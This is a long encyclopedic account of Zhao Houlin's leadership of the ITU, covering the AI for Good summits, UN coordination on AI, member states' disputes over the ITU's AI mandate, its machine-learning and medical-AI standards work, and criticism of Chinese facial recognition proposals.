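# Zhao Houlin on the AI for Good summit and international AI governance

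## Zhao Houlin, the ITU and the first AI for Good summit, to June 2017

Zhao Houlin (赵厚麟) is a Chinese telecommunications engineer who led the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for information and communication technologies, from 2015 to 2022. ITU documents give his name in Western order, as Houlin Zhao. In June 2017 the ITU and the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs prize competitions, held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, which became the ITU's yearly meeting on artificial intelligence. Zhao's views on governing AI matter mainly because he headed an agency where governments and companies write technical standards together, at a time when the UN was first working out what to do about AI. He was not an AI researcher or a regulator himself. He has continued to argue for his views since leaving office, most recently in Shanghai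 in July 2026.

### Career and office

Zhao trained in Nanjing, at what is now the Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and later took a master's degree at the University of Essex in England. He joined the ITU's staff in 1986 and stayed until he retired as Secretary-General. From 1999 to 2006 he directed its standardization bureau, which supports the committees where engineers from rival companies agree on how networks should connect. He was deputy head of the agency from 2007 to 2014. Member states elected him Secretary-General in October 2014 and re-elected him in 2018, both times unopposed.

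A group of mostly European states founded the ITU in 1865 to get telegraph messages across borders, and it became a UN specialized agency after the Second World War. More than 190 states belong to it, along with hundreds of companies and universities. Members share out radio frequencies and satellite orbits, help poorer countries build networks, and write technical standards. The ITU's standardization sector, the ITU-T, publishes these standards as Recommendations, which are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. Companies tend to follow them anyway, because their equipment has to work with everyone else's. Zhao's example at the 2017 summit was H.264, the video-compression standard that smartphones relied on to play video.

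The Secretary-General runs the secretariat, convenes meetings, puts proposals to the members and speaks for the agency. He cannot oblige a state or a company to do anything. The ITU has a binding treaty, the Radio Regulations, but states negotiate it among themselves. The Secretary-General answers to the Plenipotentiary Conference, where member states meet every four years to elect the leadership and set the ITU's mandate. Between conferences, a Council of member states oversees his work and budget.

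In *ITU Council 2017*, an address given three weeks before the summit, Zhao (2017) reported on the tasks the 2014 conference had set, pointed to savings of 5.2 million Swiss francs, and asked members to consider paying more. He also said that the ITU had to "catch up with the industry" on AI, and that the summit would be a chance to ask companies and academics how the ITU and the UN could assist them. This is an unusual way for an intergovernmental body to approach a technology it might one day want rules for. Zhao took the same approach in his later remarks in Geneva.

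### How the summit came about

Zhao signed the invitation, a circular titled *AI for Good Global Summit* (ITU, 2017), on 20 April 2017. He offered officials, UN agencies, charities, companies and AI experts a "neutral platform" for discussing the technical, social, policy and ethical issues. The stated aim was to speed up AI applications that help with poverty, hunger, health, education and the environment, and above all with the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals UN members set for 2030.

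Support inside the UN grew quickly. The circular listed ten UN partners, among them the World Health Organization (WHO) and the children's agency UNICEF. By mid-May Zhao was telling the Council that 17 agencies backed the event, and on opening day ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes "new frontier" for sustainable development* (2017) put the number at 20, besides the ITU itself. Attendance was free. Part of the money came from sponsors, including the Kay Family Foundation, two smaller firms, WikiOmni and Word4App, and the accountants PwC. Zhao's circular had pitched sponsorship as a way to "position your country or organization as an AI leader".

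According to the programme in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), the first day was for talks and most of the next two days were for working sessions in 16 "breakthrough groups". UN agencies led many of the groups on their own subjects. For example, the World Food Programme led the group on hunger, and the International Labour Organization and two other UN bodies led the one on the future of work. Each group reported its proposals to the full meeting.

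The surviving accounts of who had the idea for the summit all come from people with a stake in the answer, and none credits Zhao alone. The most detailed, IT World Canada's *The summit of AI for social good*, gives the central role to Stephen Ibaraki, a Canadian investor and futurist. It says Ibaraki met the ITU in May 2016 to discuss AI and the SDGs, and later introduced it to the team running the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a multi-year contest for using AI on global problems. Dave O'Leary, who wrote the article, was a partner in Ibaraki's venture firm, so it may overstate Ibaraki's role. AI Commons instead credits a meeting between XPRIZE and ITU leaders in early 2016, which is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's sequence of events. ITU traces the "spark" to its collaboration with the same XPRIZE contest, and an article on its website says the two organizations created the summit jointly.

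The committee lists also suggest that the idea and the organizing came from three people at least as much as from anyone else. According to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017), the steering committee consisted of Ibaraki, Amir Banifatemi of XPRIZE, and Reinhard Scholl, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau. Marcus Shingles, XPRIZE's chief executive, singled out the same three for thanks at the close of the summit.

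Zhao hosted the event in the ITU's building and under its name, invited the member states, and lobbied other UN leaders. Zhao said he asked António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, several times for a video message, which Guterres recorded the day before the opening. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, said he had tried to organize a similar gathering himself and failed. He called the turnout of UN agencies "a near miracle" and credited the ITU.

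### Zhao's opening speech

The fullest record of what Zhao said on 7 June is ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), a live-captioned transcript of the first morning. The captioners got names wrong and missed words, so the sense of his remarks is more reliable than the wording.

Zhao began with the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, and less than two weeks before the summit it had also beaten the world's top-ranked player. Zhao had discussed these matches the previous day in Helsinki, over lunch with the chairman of Nokia. He said the lunch had no agenda, but they spent more than an hour and a half of it talking about AI. According to Zhao, the chairman said that in 2016 the machine still resembled a very strong human player, and a person had some chance against it. A year later the best players could not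 win a single game, and the machine looked like God. The chairman wondered whether a machine might next treat patients better than doctors do, or sit as a judge.

Zhao also relayed the chairman's worry that the technology was advancing at exponential speed while society and governments were not keeping up. This was the closest his speech came to a warning. He plainly agreed with the chairman, but he did not say what governments should do to close the gap or what harms might follow if it stayed open. He went straight on to what the UN and industry had in common.

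To make that point, Zhao told the audience, as he had told the chairman, that Guterres, barely a month into his job, had telephoned him for about 40 minutes in early February 2017 and asked the ITU for briefings on AI. Zhao concluded that the head of the UN and the head of Nokia saw the same challenges and opportunities, and that the UN was "a good friend of industry". The heads of UN agencies then discussed AI in March. Zhao said those who spoke were interested, though some proposals had raised concerns. He did not describe the proposals or the concerns.

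He then told the audience what he called a secret, that Guterres had proposed a special advisory committee on AI. Zhao was to have started work on it at the end of March, but Guterres had since suggested waiting until after the summit so that participants could first offer their views on how UN agencies might work with industry. Intellectual Property Watch's *Summit*, a journalist's report from the first day, confirms that Zhao announced the proposal in public. As Zhao presented it, the delay made the summit more important, because a conference with no power to decide anything was now supposed to inform the design of a UN body. Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, after Zhao had left office.

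In the meantime, on Guterres's recommendation, Zhao was to hold informal consultations about how UN agencies could work with companies and academics. He said the purpose was to promote AI innovation and create a good environment for its development. He added that Guterres regarded the summit as a UN event rather than an ITU one.

Near the end, Zhao said he and the industry leaders he had talked to believed that human intelligence was still more powerful than AI, "at least at this moment", because people have imagination, whereas AI learned from the data people gave it. Later that morning, Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal researcher who helped to develop deep learning, described laboratory systems that produced images and speech that were not in their training data, and he was willing to call this creative. He thought the field was still "very, very far" from human-level AI, but he argued that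 AI could generate something new before reaching that level. This is hard to reconcile with Zhao's use of imagination to distinguish human intelligence from AI.

### The speakers who asked for safeguards

Zhao's opening speech did not mention weapons, privacy, jobs or bias. Guterres's message just before it covered more of these topics in barely two minutes. Guterres (2017), in *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit*, listed cybersecurity, human rights, privacy and the labour market as real concerns, and said developing countries faced the highest risk of being left behind.

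Margaret Chan, then head of the WHO, said she would find it hard to promote AI in the many countries she had visited where most health facilities lacked electricity or running water. She asked what use an early cancer diagnosis is in a country that cannot offer treatment, and whether a patient can sue a machine for malpractice. She concluded that regulators must settle these questions before a medical AI product reaches the market.

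Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief and Guterres's personal representative at the summit, said several states already had weapons systems that could select and attack targets without a human decision. These were mostly in settings far from civilians, she said, but no technical barrier prevented their use elsewhere. No multilateral standards covered military AI. A group of government experts would discuss autonomous weapons that November, under an existing treaty on conventional arms. Frank La Rue of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, wanted social policy to develop alongside technical policy, and worried that connection efforts would favour cities, where investment pays, over the rural poor.

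Intellectual Property Watch described a day divided between enthusiasts and UN representatives who urged caution. Zhao was the UN official hosting the event, but his tone was closer to that of the industry speakers. This is partly because companies are members of the ITU and he needed them to take part. The difference can also be overstated. When the moderator, the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach, asked Chan what should be done about the problems she had raised, she proposed more meetings like this one. Bengio opposed slowing research down and wanted regulation to apply where people use the systems, mostly in products.

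Zhao did not ask whether industry's interests might diverge from the public's. Wallach did, asking Peter Lee of Microsoft whether companies under commercial pressure could be relied on to oversee themselves or needed more direction from outside. Lee did not quite answer the question, replying that responsibility belonged to the whole technology community, including researchers.

On later panels, speakers also disagreed about rules for AI. Robert Kirkpatrick, who ran UN Global Pulse, the UN's data-analysis unit, complained that data had fallen into the hands of an opaque and unregulated industry. He could foresee international "soft law" and potentially a convention on AI. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington thought any fixed set of rules would become outdated, too strict in some places and too lax in others. Russell, who compared AI to the story of King Midas, worried instead that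 a capable machine would carry out exactly the purpose people gave it, when people have a long record of stating their purposes badly.

### What the closing session concluded

By the last afternoon the 16 groups had produced a long list of suggestions. ITU's record of them includes model privacy laws that countries could adopt on their own, a non-profit body to match AI researchers with humanitarian projects, and a shared repository of case studies. The group on prosperity discussed a tax on AI to offset job losses but did not settle on a clear direction. Nobody voted on the suggestions, and they were not binding.

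According to the captioned record (ITU, 2017), the final speakers mostly tried to lower expectations of the technology. Russell warned UN agencies not to believe that collecting data and applying deep learning would solve their problems. He also warned his colleagues that working with the UN takes patience, as he had once spent two years negotiating a zero-dollar contract with the organization that monitors nuclear tests. Peter Norvig, research director at Google, compared AI to the raisins in raisin bread, because most of any solution consists of other things, such as trucks, shovels and the trust of villagers.

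The one sharp exchange was about ownership. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, had proposed an international laboratory for AI modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Russell doubted the comparison because AI did not need a giant machine. A speaker from the floor replied that the purpose was to give the public a share in a technology that a few corporations would otherwise own. Russell accepted the aim but was not convinced that a large new institution was the way to achieve it.

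Zhao spoke last. He acknowledged that privacy, safety and ethics had been an important part of the discussions, and repeated Chan's remark that nobody was yet sure of knowing all the questions. He then said that participants had agreed on one point, the need for a platform where governments, industry and others could discuss these matters and find ways to use AI for good. This was the summit's main conclusion. It was modest, and very close to the neutral platform the ITU had been offering since Zhao's invitation in April. He went further on the event's home page, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2017* (2017), where he called the ITU "well placed to guide AI innovation" towards the SDGs. Participants had given clear support only to hosting a discussion, which is a different job from guiding a technology.

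Shingles had cautioned a few minutes earlier that it is not easy to move forward after a summit like this. Zhao did not mention the advisory committee again, and the follow-up he announced was all within his power to deliver. He would brief Guterres on the discussions, and the ITU would make AI the theme of its 2018 World Telecommunication and Information Society Day and of the first special issue of its new journal.

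## The summits of 2018 to 2022 and the case for a UN role

### From discussion to projects, 2018 and 2019

The ITU wanted the second summit, on 15–17 May 2018, to produce projects as well as discussion. According to its February press release, *2nd ‘AI for Good Global Summit’ takes action to ensure AI benefits* (2018), teams would propose uses of AI that could start soon, and mentors from government, industry, universities and civil society would judge them. The mentors would consider whether each project was feasible and could grow, how global the problem was, who would champion the project, and whether it addressed a market failure that governments and industry could not deal with themselves.

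Teams working on satellite imagery, health care, smart cities and trust in AI made 35 proposals, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2018). The satellite team wanted to predict deforestation, track livestock and supply data for insuring small farmers. The cities team proposed an "Internet of Cities" to help cities copy each other's successful projects. Zhao told the closing session that the summit had built support for more than 30 projects, but he did not say who would pay for them.

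In ITU's captioned record of that session, Zhao put attendance at more than 800 people from more than 60 countries, with 32 UN partners. He admitted that few Africans had come. He had promoted the summit at a meeting in Africa only the week before, too late for experts there to arrange to join, and he said ITU would have to work much harder to reach such regions.

The third summit, on 28–31 May 2019, had 37 UN partners and Microsoft as its main sponsor. ITU (2019) reported that participants agreed on the need for an "AI Commons", a shared stock of data, knowledge and computing resources that would help promising projects spread. More than 20 organizations backed it, including XPRIZE, PwC and the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Zhao said AI and data needed to be "a shared resource" if people were serious about expanding AI for good, which was a bold thing to say in front of companies whose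 business depends on keeping data private. The ITU said the commons would align the incentives of data owners and AI specialists, but did not explain how.

One of the 2018 proposals seems to have moved slowly after the summit. The satellite team had suggested a "global service platform", common infrastructure that would save each new satellite project from building its own. In January 2020 about 100 people from industry, universities, governments and UN agencies met to plan a wider AI and Data Commons initiative, and the satellite platform became its Project Zero. Two years after the summit, the Chinese edition of the ITU's magazine, ITU News' *人工智能（AI）惠及人类* (2020), still described the platform as something the initiative would build and reported no working service. In the same issue Fred Werner, head of strategic engagement at the ITU's standardization bureau, wrote that tracking the SDGs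 from space could be a game changer but needed large-scale collaboration and a lot of money.

Two focus groups that grew out of the summits, on AI for health and on automated driving, made more progress, probably because the ITU could run them itself under its own standards procedures.

### Online all year, 2020 to 2022

Pandemic travel restrictions forced the 2020 summit online, and the ITU turned it into a programme that ran all year. In an ITU News editorial, Zhao presented this as a gain because continuous activity could take AI for Good into more areas. The first webinar, on 27 March, was about South Korea's response to COVID-19. Sessions on automated vehicles, gender bias, food and the environment followed by early May, and on 15 May five start-ups each had four minutes to pitch to mentors. Online sessions spared African experts the trip to Geneva, but were inaccessible to the half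 of the world's population that was still offline.

The summit stayed online in 2021. In *UN activities on AI report to launch at WTPF-21*, published that December, Zhao (2021) counted 38 UN partners and announced an "AI for Good Neural Network" for the following year. This was a website where people could network and share content, and it used AI to connect them. When the ITU launched it, Zhao said it served the UN in ways "not possible just a few years ago", according to ITWeb Africa's *ITU unveils AI platform to hasten community development*.

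In this period, Zhao measured success mostly by partners and projects. The UN report he introduced in December 2021 covered more than 200 AI projects from 40 UN bodies, up from just over 30 bodies in an earlier edition. The agencies had developed these projects themselves, so the total is evidence of interest across the UN more than of the summit's achievements. It also doesn't show how many of the projects worked.

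### Zhao's argument for the UN

Zhao's case for a UN role, spread across his speeches, editorials and forewords, comes to four claims: AI crosses borders and sectors, no single agency covers it, the ITU can offer a neutral platform where governments, companies and researchers meet, and a common understanding of the technology should come before rules.

He gave the most support to the claim that no single organization can cover AI. In his foreword to *Here’s what the UN is doing to leverage AI for good*, an ITU survey of UN work, he pointed to more than 30 agencies using AI on problems from humanitarian crises to climate change. He then listed job losses, autonomous weapons and biased algorithms, and concluded that "no nation, company or organization can meet these challenges alone". This is a persuasive case for cooperation, since an agency that understands labour markets is unlikely to understand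 weapons, but it does not show that the UN should bring organizations together, or that the ITU should do so within the UN. By 2022 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments, were also working on AI.

Zhao assumed that AI crosses borders, which few people would dispute, but some of the problems AI raises are national. For example, a country's own health regulator usually decides whether to approve a medical AI product.

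Zhao also said in the February 2018 press release that the ITU was providing "a neutral platform for international dialogue", but gave no reason to think it neutral except that it was the UN agency for information technology. Chaesub Lee, director of the standardization bureau, came closer to giving a reason in ITU News' *Artificial intelligence for global good* (2018), where he said the UN could convene everyone involved in "an impartial debate". The claim of neutrality is more plausible for disputes between states than for those between companies and their critics. Saudi Arabia was a leading sponsor in 2018, and Microsoft was the main one in 2019. Zhao did not explain how the ITU would prevent sponsors from influencing the programme, though sponsorship does not prove that either of them did.

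Zhao said the platform would build "a common understanding" of what AI could do. His focus on understanding, partnerships and projects implied that rules should wait, though he did not say so outright. Lee went further and expected common understanding to bring more consistent policies. Understanding a technology before regulating it is sensible, but Zhao never said how much understanding would be enough or who would write the rules afterwards. Waiting also had drawbacks, because companies were putting AI into use in the meantime.

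### What he said about risks

Zhao spoke about risks more often after the first summit. Opening the 2018 summit, he said the spread of AI into everyday life, backed by big data, had "serious implications for privacy and security" (Saez, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence For Good*, Intellectual Property Watch). In an ITU News editorial that year, he added worsening inequality and the disruption of employment, and wrote that handling these challenges might be as difficult as delivering the benefits. In 2019 he named trust, job displacement and bias in algorithms (UN News, *Artificial intelligence summit focuses on fighting hunger, climate crisis and transition to*), and in the later foreword he mentioned autonomous weapons.

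Zhao nearly always offered collaboration as the remedy. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit gets off to a roaring start* quotes him as saying at the 2019 opening that safe and inclusive AI would require "unprecedented collaboration". He did not propose particular safeguards or say which risk was most urgent. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Margaret Chan's successor at the WHO, was more enthusiastic about AI in 2018 than she had been, but he still called on governments to put "appropriate guardrails in place", as Saez noted. Zhao's statements did not assign anyone such a duty.

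### Development and the digital divide

Zhao argued that AI could speed up progress on the SDGs, but only for people able to use it. He was more comfortable discussing development, because connecting people was already the ITU's job. In his 2018 opening speech, he said AI could help with crop yields, natural disasters and medical diagnosis. He also hoped it would help bring broadband to those who needed it most, and so help close the digital divide that kept people from using AI.

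His deputy, Malcolm Johnson, explained why connections had to come first. In New York that June, Johnson (2018) argued in *Side event to the STI Forum* that AI needs vast amounts of data, which countries only produce once most of life has gone digital. This requires affordable broadband, which half the world did not have. He concluded that developing countries had the most to gain from AI and might also have the most to lose.

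Figures from the 2018 summit support the concern, since an AI tutor is little help to a student who cannot get online. IISD recorded the UN's youth envoy, Jayathma Wickramanayake, as saying that 94% of young people in developed countries used the internet, compared with 67% in developing countries and 30% in the least developed ones.

Zhao's priorities were clearest in his speeches outside the summit. In his opening remarks to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development on 10 June 2020, he mentioned AI in only one sentence, about using the summit's experts against COVID-19 (Zhao, *Opening Remarks*, 2020). Most of the rest was about networks and access, including a new platform for keeping networks running during the pandemic, health advice by text message, and digital skills training for young people in Africa. The pandemic explains much of this emphasis, but the emphasis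 was consistent with the rest of his time in office. In September 2022 he told the ITU's members that equitable access to technology was "not just a moral responsibility" but essential for prosperity (Telecom Review Asia, *ITU PP-22 convenes to shape global digital transformation*, 2022).

People need more than a connection to benefit from AI. At the ITU's own session on the environment in May 2020, Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the Quebec AI institute Mila, described offering to help non-profit groups in Montreal with AI. Most of them replied by asking "What data?", or whether she could teach them to use Excel. Her experience suggests that missing data and skills can hold people back even in a city with plenty of broadband. Zhao acknowledged both problems. He told the 2018 summit that there could be no good AI without good data, and in his foreword he passed on the agencies' call for better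 data skills.

### Joint work inside the UN

The best support for Zhao's case is that other UN agencies accepted the ITU as a coordinator. In 2019 the Chief Executives Board, made up of the heads of UN agencies, considered a joint plan for helping developing countries with AI. The ITU had coordinated the drafting and had asked Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for an independent contribution to build on. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map for supporting capacity* (2019) resembles Zhao's argument in places. Its first measure is to help connect the half of the world that was offline.

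But the plan was more thorough than his speeches. It covered data, skills, law and human rights as well as infrastructure. It also sorted possible actions by how much was known about AI's effects. Where the effects were clear, agencies could act at once; where there were only strong hypotheses, they should gather evidence; and where the technology was too new to judge, they should allow experiments within guardrails. This is a more careful version of putting understanding before rules, because it calls for safeguards even when the effects are uncertain.

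The plan was internal and listed measures that agencies "may consider pursuing". It did not bind governments or companies. The International Monetary Fund declined to endorse it because of its mandate.

In October 2020 a committee under the same board set up the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which the ITU led jointly with UNESCO. It has since grown to more than 50 UN bodies, according to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*. The group shares information and tries to keep the agencies' policies consistent, but it coordinates only the UN's own work. Guterres also wanted an advisory body on AI. His 2020 roadmap for digital cooperation, summarized in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, still included a plan for one, three years after Zhao had told the first summit to expect it.

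### What member states would allow

The ITU's member states were more cautious than its UN partners. At the 2018 Plenipotentiary Conference in Dubai, they spent many hours on a resolution about AI and then dropped it. RIPE Labs' *ITU Plenipotentiary 2018* (2018) reported that the resolution failed because the two sides could not agree on a proposal to exclude "regulatory guidance or governance for AI technologies" from the ITU's work. RIPE Labs is the blog of a European internet address registry, which was pleased that the ITU's remit stayed the same. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, also reported a fundamental disagreement over how far the ITU should be involved.

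The dispute was partly about trust. In *Recap of the 2018 ITU Plenipotentiary*, the internet governance consultant Dickinson (2018) explained that many developing countries could not yet judge whether new digital services were useful or harmful. They wanted advice from an organization they trusted, and they trusted the ITU more than they trusted rich countries. Many developed countries feared "mission creep" into fields where the ITU had no expertise. Dickinson saw merit on both sides, because ITU staff know telecommunications but not fields such as financial services, while specialist agencies may fail if they build digital tools without technical help.

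Zhao's summit had become part of this dispute. Before the conference, Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, listed the summit among the ITU's activities beyond telecommunications, the agency's only formal responsibility. Zhao won his second term at the same conference, so states could be content with him as Secretary-General while disagreeing about what the ITU should do on AI.

Members did agree on a resolution in Bucharest in October 2022, in Zhao's last months in office. By then, European states that supported a narrow remit had submitted their own draft, CEPT's *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs and the 2030 Sustainable Development* (2022), whose title tied AI to telecommunications. USCIB, an American business group, had been wary of any ITU work on AI but supported looking at how AI could make networks more efficient.

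The final text, the ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), stayed close to that approach. It directs the ITU to work on AI "within its mandate and core competencies", mainly by using AI to improve networks and by building networks that can support AI. It also tells the Secretary-General to keep working with other UN agencies through AI for Good. The words "regulation" and "governance" do not appear. Global Partners Digital, a British digital rights group, noted in *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* (2022) that this was the ITU's first resolution on AI. The group expected modest results, such as guidance documents and toolkits, but warned that the text might later encourage attempts to widen the ITU's role.

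Zhao therefore left office with formal support from ITU members for the summit and for cooperation with other agencies. They had accepted the ITU as a meeting place but had not given it authority to turn what people learned there into rules on AI.

### The criticism of "AI for good"

Other critics objected to the whole idea of looking for good uses of AI, arguing that it encourages "techno-solutionism", the treatment of political and social problems as technical ones, and gives companies a flattering stage. In a 2019 article for WIRED, *AI For Good Is Often Bad*, Latonero criticised the field as a whole and named the summit as one of several examples, alongside programmes run by Google and Huawei. He disclosed that he had spoken at the summit twice. He thought many of the projects deserved excitement, but that good intentions were not enough when deploying AI for people in greatest need.

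Two critiques from 2021 were also general. Arora (2021), in *AI isn’t going to save us*, criticized technology companies and their "self-defined goodness", opening with the example of an Intel camera system that uses AI to spot suspected elephant poachers. Corporations and Health Watch's *Beyond ‘AI for Social Good’ (AI4SG)* (2021) argued that the companies that stand to profit from AI shape many AI4SG initiatives and present deep social problems as a shortage of data. It added that the good projects can distract from more routine uses of AI that increase inequality.

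These objections partly apply to Zhao's summits. The organizers usually answer, as in ITU's *Action-oriented community building*, that they connect AI developers with "problem owners", the people who have the problem. This only works if the problem owners are free to decide that AI is the wrong tool. The 2019 UN plan included a request that agencies consider alternative technologies before choosing AI, but the criteria ITU published for its 2018 mentors had no such safeguard. Critics did get a hearing at the summit. At the 2020 session on gender bias, Kaitlin Kraft-Buchman of the advocacy group Women@TheTable asked for fewer pizza-delivery apps and more AI for social welfare, and the panel concluded that bias was more a human problem than a technical one.

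The most serious complaint about the summit came in July 2025, two and a half years after Zhao left. Abeba Birhane, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, had accepted an invitation to give a keynote on techno-solutionism. She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that about two hours before the talk the organizers asked her to change her slides or hold an informal conversation instead. She removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and cut a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data. She refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" with the logos of Microsoft, Amazon and other companies. The organizers first told her to withdraw, then let her speak with the slide included.

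Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, added that she had submitted the slides a week earlier. She also counted 82 speakers on the main stage, of whom 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society organizations. According to a note published with a shorter version of her account on the news site Coda Story, the ITU replied that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints", but did not deny asking for the cuts. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Birhane broadened her criticism to how companies and international organizations use the phrase "AI for good".

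Birhane's complaint concerns decisions made under Zhao's successor, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, so it is not evidence that Zhao's staff edited anyone's slides. It is still relevant to his claim of neutrality, because he built the summit around company participation, accepted companies' sponsorship, and left no public rule on what speakers could say about them.

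## AI standards at the ITU and the dispute over Chinese influence

Companies could speak at the summit and sponsor it, but the ITU's standards work let them write the text of the standards. This work led to a sharper dispute over whether Chinese companies were using the ITU to spread their surveillance technology, and whether having a Chinese Secretary-General made this easier.

### How an AI topic becomes a standard

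The process usually starts with a contribution, a short paper in which a member state, company or university proposes new work, offers draft text or suggests changes to an existing standard. The member sends it to one of the ITU-T's study groups, standing committees that each cover a field such as multimedia or future networks. According to ITU's *Standards development*, a small team of experts then works out which standards the topic needs and drafts them.

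New subjects such as AI often begin instead in a focus group, a temporary group that anyone can join free of charge, including non-members of the ITU. A focus group cannot adopt a standard. Its output either remains a report or goes to a study group, which may turn it into a draft Recommendation.

Although the ITU is an intergovernmental body, its member states have limited control over the approval of most standards. According to ITU's *Standards approval*, the vast majority take a fast track introduced in 2001. Once a study group agrees that a text is mature, the secretariat posts it for four weeks for comment by states and companies. If nobody raises more than an editorial point, the text becomes a Recommendation. Otherwise experts revise it and post it for another three weeks, or the study group takes it up again. Approval takes two months on average, compared with about four years until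 the mid-1990s. Only standards with regulatory implications take the slower traditional route, where governments have the decisive say. The fast track treats silence as agreement, and a ministry with few engineers can easily miss a draft it would have opposed.

More than 6,000 Recommendations are in force. They are voluntary but commercially important, because a company with patents on a technology in a standard can collect fees from everyone who uses it. *Countering China's Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union* (Schaefer and Pletka, 2022) cites an estimate that royalties on such patents in 5G mobile networks were $20 billion in 2020. Governments that cannot afford to write their own technical rules may also copy the ITU's standards into policy or purchasing. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital said in the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN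 facial recognition standards* that African states tended to follow China and the ITU for this reason.

### Machine learning in mobile networks

In November 2017 the study group on future networks set up a focus group on machine learning, which worked from January 2018 to July 2020, according to ITU's *Focus Group on Machine Learning for Future Networks including 5G*. The group was meant to help phone companies use machine learning to run their networks. A network contains equipment from many manufacturers, and software that predicts congestion is of little use if it cannot read the data from that equipment.

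The group's best-known result is Recommendation Y.3172, which describes a common architecture. The architecture is built around a "pipeline", a chain of components that collects data from the network, runs a model on the data and passes the result to equipment that can act on it. Other components manage the pipelines. According to ITU's *Architectural framework for machine learning in future networks including IMT-2020* (2019), the study group sent the text for final review on 14 March 2019, and it became a Recommendation on 22 June. This took 14 weeks despite using the fast-track process. Members approved the text with substantial changes, according to its status code, as defined in ITU's *Alternative Approval Process (AAP)*.

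The focus group approved ten specifications. By the time it closed, the study group had turned three into Recommendations and published a fourth, a collection of use cases, as a supplement, as ITU (2020) told other standards bodies. A draft on marketplaces for machine learning models was well advanced, and the study group had only just received the other five. One of those five proposed a "sandbox" where operators could test a model before using it on a live network. Operators worried that a model trained on incomplete data might behave unexpectedly and make the service worse. The ITU also ran a competition in 2020 to try out the architecture, and several hundred professionals and students signed up.

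This engineering work was useful and fits the narrow AI mandate that member states gave the ITU in 2022, but it had little to do with the hunger, inequality and job losses that Zhao talked about at the summits.

### Testing medical AI

The ITU and the WHO were more ambitious when they set up a focus group on AI for health in July 2018, two months after the second summit. Its chairman was Thomas Wiegand, a Berlin engineer who had helped develop H.264, the video standard Zhao had held up as an example in 2017.

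The group wanted to make claims about medical AI comparable. A developer's report that its program detects a disease very accurately means little if the test cases resembled the training data or if competitors used easier tests. The group proposed that specialists in each medical problem, from tuberculosis to snakebite, agree on what a program should do and how to score it. They would then assemble test cases with reliable diagnoses and keep them secret. Developers would submit their programs to an independent evaluator, which would run them all on the same cases.

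The test cases must stay secret because a developer who has seen them can tune a program to pass. Hospitals also have to be willing to share patient data, and the cases must come from enough countries for the result to hold in more than a few. Even then, a program that does well on stored cases may fail in a busy clinic.

The group delivered mainly reports and guidance, and no health regulator has to use its methods. The WHO used the group's work on regulation in advice for governments that it published in October 2023. By then the WHO, the ITU and the UN's intellectual property agency had launched a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health.

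### Zhao and the standardization bureau

Chaesub Lee, a Korean engineer, directed the standardization bureau throughout Zhao's eight years as Secretary-General. Member states elected Lee separately from Zhao. Lee's staff supported the study groups and focus groups, where members did the drafting.

Zhao wrote an editorial for the 2018 issue of ITU News that also carried an interview with Lee, and the two pieces reflect their different roles. Zhao did not mention standards. Lee expected the ITU's main near-term contribution to AI to be standards for managing data, because developers were struggling with its availability and quality. He also said the machine learning group would define data formats and ways to protect security and privacy.

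Although Zhao had once run the same bureau, he did not say what AI standards should contain. When he stood for re-election, he listed AI among a dozen technical tasks, between cybersecurity and financial inclusion (ITU News' *Houlin Zhao Candidate for the post of ITU Secretary-General* (2018)). Most of the credit for Y.3172 belongs to the engineers who wrote it and the bureau that supported them.

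### The facial recognition proposals

On 1 December 2019 the Financial Times reported, based on leaked documents, that Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The companies included the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, the camera manufacturer Dahua, and the state-owned operator China Telecom. According to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*, the facial recognition draft would require storing people's race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars in a database. *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Regarding Technical Standard-Setting* (2023), a submission by the American technology think tank ITIF, adds that the suggested uses included police checks in public places and comparing a list of fugitives with the local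 population.

Such standards have an ordinary technical justification. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) described the proposals as a way for different companies' surveillance systems to work together, which could keep a city from depending on one supplier. Compatibility would also make it easier to combine separate cameras into one system for tracking people. Recording race is harder to defend because it makes ethnic profiling easier, and Axios noted that China had built much of its surveillance industry while detaining more than a million Uighurs.

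Critics also objected that the drafts went beyond technical specifications into policy. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a free-expression group, said the ITU's standards meetings had almost no experts on human rights, consumer protection or data protection. A source working with the ITU told the Financial Times that a proposed standard for smart street lights closely matched one of ZTE's own products.

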